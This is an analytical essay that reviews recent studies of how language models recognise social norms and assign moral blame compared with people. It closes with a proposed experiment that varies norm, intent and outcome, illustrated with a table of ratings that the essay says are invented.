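Models did much worse when they had to recognise norms in a video. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on first-person recordings of everyday activities. In one, a hiker is stuck in the mud, and a norm of helping her conflicts with a norm of keeping a safe distance. The model had to choose the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best justification. People got both right 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.0 per cent for o4-mini and 49.8 per cent for GPT-4.1. Giving the same answer to every question would have scored 25.3 per cent.

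Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed over 70 per cent of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and under 25 per cent to misperceiving the scene. The size of the gap between people and models partly reflects how they built the test. They discarded questions that models could answer without the video, which removed some of the easiest ones for models. They also had two people check every answer, which removed or repaired questions that confused people. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

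The two results are compatible. A phrase such as "reading in church" names the behaviour and the place. With a video, the model has to work out which details matter before it can apply a norm, as would a delivery robot in a hospital.

### Verdicts that depend on the telling

If blame responds to norms, intentions and outcomes, retelling a story without changing any of them should not change the blame. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all released between late 2024 and spring 2025, judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model then rewrote the stories, and the four judged them again.

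Retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of the models' verdicts. Trivial edits, such as different weather, changed only 7.5 per cent, about as many as changed when the models judged the same text twice. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

The instructions also affected the verdicts. When the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning first, 22.8 per cent of verdicts on the original stories changed. When they gave the models a story with no instructions, 55 per cent changed, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. Many of these answers offered support and practical advice instead of a judgment. A person who tells a chatbot about a quarrel may therefore get a much milder response than a researcher who asks the same model for a verdict.

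In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with a statement that he did nothing wrong, three models blamed him. The new sentence does not change what he did, but it could make him seem less willing to consider her feelings, and people might react to it too. The researchers did not ask people to judge the rewritten stories, so their results show that the models' verdicts are unstable, but not that people's are steadier.

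Verdicts that no one was at fault were the least stable. Across all the rewritings, 54.0 per cent of them changed, compared with 50.6 per cent of verdicts that blamed everyone and 8.9 per cent of those that blamed the other party. The models may have had trouble with any story in which the fault did not lie with one side. The lack of a clear norm violation could also have made no-fault verdicts unstable, but it would not explain why verdicts that blamed everyone changed almost as often.

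In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), Kim and Flanigan tested whether social pressure could change a model's answer. They told nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40 per cent of their wrong answers under helpful pressure and abandoned 32 per cent of their right ones under misleading pressure. On moral questions, both figures were about 37 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

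The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Before any pressure, the models chose the benchmark's answer to the moral questions 50.3 per cent of the time, and guessing would have scored 50. If their first answers were unrelated to the benchmark's labels, the split into right and wrong answers was effectively random, and there was no reason to expect the models to respond to pressure differently in the two groups. Considering what most people think is also not obviously a mistake, since norms depend partly on shared expectations.

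### Which details change a judgment

A model should change its judgment when a relevant detail of the story changes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave dilemmas to 22 models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each dilemma, a person could break a moral rule to achieve some good. Sauter and Schirmer then stated the good consequences more explicitly, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family.

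Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The stated consequences had the largest effect on most models, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and relationships. However, consequences did not simply override the rule. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually favoured keeping it, and a model whose chance of breaking it rose from 20 to 35 per cent would still keep it most of the time.

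In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, relationships moved judgments by 12.2 points, suffering by 10.5 and stated consequences by 8.3. The survey is too small to establish that order firmly. It is more useful for showing that models whose choices resembled people's in the original dilemmas did not necessarily change them for the same reasons. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes 2.5, a small model from 2023, on 35 per cent. Yet the changes in OpenHermes's choices followed people's more closely when the researchers added consequences (a correlation of .52, against .40 for GPT-4o mini) or suffering (.61 against .50).

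Models also differ from people in how seriously they treat different violations. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to early-2025 models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, to rate how wrong 116 acts were. Most models rated harm and unfairness more severely than a sample of Americans did, and disloyalty and disobedience less severely. Larger and more capable models generally differed more from the sample. Most models would therefore tend to judge an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year less harshly than people would. Neither study asked about blame, but both suggest that a model can recognise a norm and still weigh it differently than people do.

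### Expecting too much punishment

Recognising a violation is also different from knowing how people will respond to it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 871 Americans about 450 everyday violations. For each violation, participants said what family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would do and should do. "Do nothing" made up 22 per cent of the responses they expected from family and close friends, 38 per cent from acquaintances and 60 per cent from strangers.

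The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models, all from 2025, the same questions. The models predicted gossip and confrontation too often where people expected inaction, though most of them predicted more inaction from strangers. When asked what observers *should* do, the models chose gossip less and direct confrontation more, while people still favoured restraint.

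The models did not make these errors simply because they overestimated how bad the violations were. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated wrongness and inappropriateness about as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated both lower. The models seem to treat a violation as a sufficient reason to intervene, whereas people also consider whether an observer is close enough to the violator to be justified in speaking up. Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain more outrage than everyday restraint, which seems likely, since people seldom write about choosing not to object. They did not test this explanation or check whether different wording would change the results.

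The human answers are predictions too, and people may overestimate how often others intervene (most passengers in the Athens subway did not). The models' answers may therefore differ more from real behaviour than from the survey. If the owner of a loose dog asked a model how his neighbours would react, the answer might lead him to expect more hostility than he would meet. But the models' answers are forecasts and recommendations about sanctions, so they do not show that the models assign too much blame.

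### The same verdict for different reasons

Researchers often count how many of a model's verdicts match those of most people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. Three people judged each of 500 short moral cases and, for most kinds of case, chose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all from 2025, matched the majority verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

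In one case, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected his excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car does not cancel a duty to pay a toll. Every model chose "morally wrong", apparently because it was judging the theft.

The difference was common in cases about duties and excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time. People also mentioned broken promises more often than the models did. A model that condemns the theft will give the right verdict on this driver, but it may misjudge an honest driver with an equally irrelevant excuse.

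People and models differ less in their reasons than some of these figures suggest. People could choose several moral principles, and Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. In everyday cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. In cases about duties, it was 0.27 and 0.24. So even people who agreed on a verdict often gave different reasons. The study also had only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, so the habits of one or two could have affected the results.

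Even without these data, there is good reason to doubt that agreement in verdicts shows that two judges blame for the same reasons, because violations and harm often occur together in ordinary life. Suppose a test contains 100 stories, of which 45 have both a violation and harm, 45 have neither, 5 have only a violation and 5 have only harm. A judge who blames only for harm and a judge who blames only for violations will agree on 90 of them. If the test instead contained equal numbers of all four kinds, like the four versions of the playground story, they would agree on only half.

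Asking a model for the reasons behind its verdict helps but is not conclusive. Machidon and colleagues point out that the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

### A defence of the models

Some poor results may come from giving models the wrong task. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote lists of points a good answer should cover. Models had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points in ordinary answers. But a sensible answer may leave out a consideration that its author knows about and thinks unimportant.

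Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write the lists, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points, compared with 88.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 83.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first two models date from early 2026 and the third from 2025. In a further comparison, there were 2.26 times as many points found only in the models' lists as points found only in the philosophers' lists. Of the philosophers' lists, 44 per cent broke the benchmark's rule that points should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

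This is a strong objection to treating an omission as ignorance, and it also applies to other tests. A model that chooses "morally wrong" at the toll booth might still say that the excuse is irrelevant if asked. But the new task hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored only 53.5 per cent on its ordinary answers but covered 86.2 per cent of the points on the new task, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know nearly everything relevant. The alternative is that a long list of general concerns is enough to cover most of what a philosopher writes.

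Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is different from organising them into a sound answer. Judging blame requires the second ability, because an observer of the playground accident has to notice that the owner meant no harm and then weigh that fact correctly against the missing leash. Zhu and Lazar's defence makes it plausible that models recognise the relevant considerations, but leaves open whether those considerations determine the models' verdicts.

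### Varying norm, intent and outcome

Drawing on the psychology of blame, researchers could run a more direct test by varying the norm, the agent's intent and the outcome independently, then comparing how each change affects the blame that models and people assign. The story of the professor and the pens would work well. The department could either forbid or allow professors to take pens. The professor could take one on purpose or pick it up believing that it is his own. The receptionist could then lose an important message because she has no pen, or find another in time.

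The table gives invented ratings of blame, from 0 to 100, for the eight versions.

| Professors may take pens | How he takes it | Message | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | On purpose | Lost | 70 | 90 | 75 |
| No | On purpose | Saved | 60 | 80 | 45 |
| No | By mistake | Lost | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| No | By mistake | Saved | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Yes | On purpose | Lost | 15 | 35 | 35 |
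| Yes | On purpose | Saved | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | By mistake | Lost | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Yes | By mistake | Saved | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Model B's ratings differ from people's by about 11 points on average and Model A's by 20, so Model B would do better on a test of agreement. But the ban adds an average of 37.5 points to blame for both people and Model A, while the lost message adds only 10. For Model B, the ban adds 27.5 points and the lost message 32.5. Model A is too harsh, but it responds to the ban and the lost message as people do, so subtracting 20 points from its ratings would correct them. No such adjustment would correct Model B's ratings, because it responds more to the lost message than to the ban.

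A proper test would use new stories, because a model's training data may include the well-known ones and their results. Researchers should vary the wording and use both first-person and third-person versions, so that they don't mistake an effect of wording or perspective for an effect of the rule. Each version should go into a separate conversation, since a model that sees two together could infer what the researchers are comparing. Another separate conversation should ask whether the professor broke a rule. If the model recognises the violation but assigns the same blame whether or not the professor broke the rule, it can identify the norm but doesn't apply it when judging blame.

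Developers might not want a model to copy every part of the human pattern. For example, a model that ignored moral luck would judge differently from people, but not necessarily worse. Developers could still use the comparison to learn which features influence the model's blame and decide which ones should.

Nobody appears to have published this full test on language models. The closest study is *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), which compared people with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023. It varied whether a harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it came from an action or an omission. People and Claude both gave lower permissibility ratings when the harm was avoidable and served as a means. However, the study did not change the rule while keeping the conduct the same, and it asked about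 permissibility and intention instead of blame.

The earlier paper *MoCa* (2023) compared people's judgments of cause and permissibility with those of models up to GPT-4, and generally found that larger models' judgments were closer to people's. It did not vary norm, intent and outcome in combination to measure blame either. Since Cushman's experiments with people never varied the norm, the full test would need new data from both people and models.
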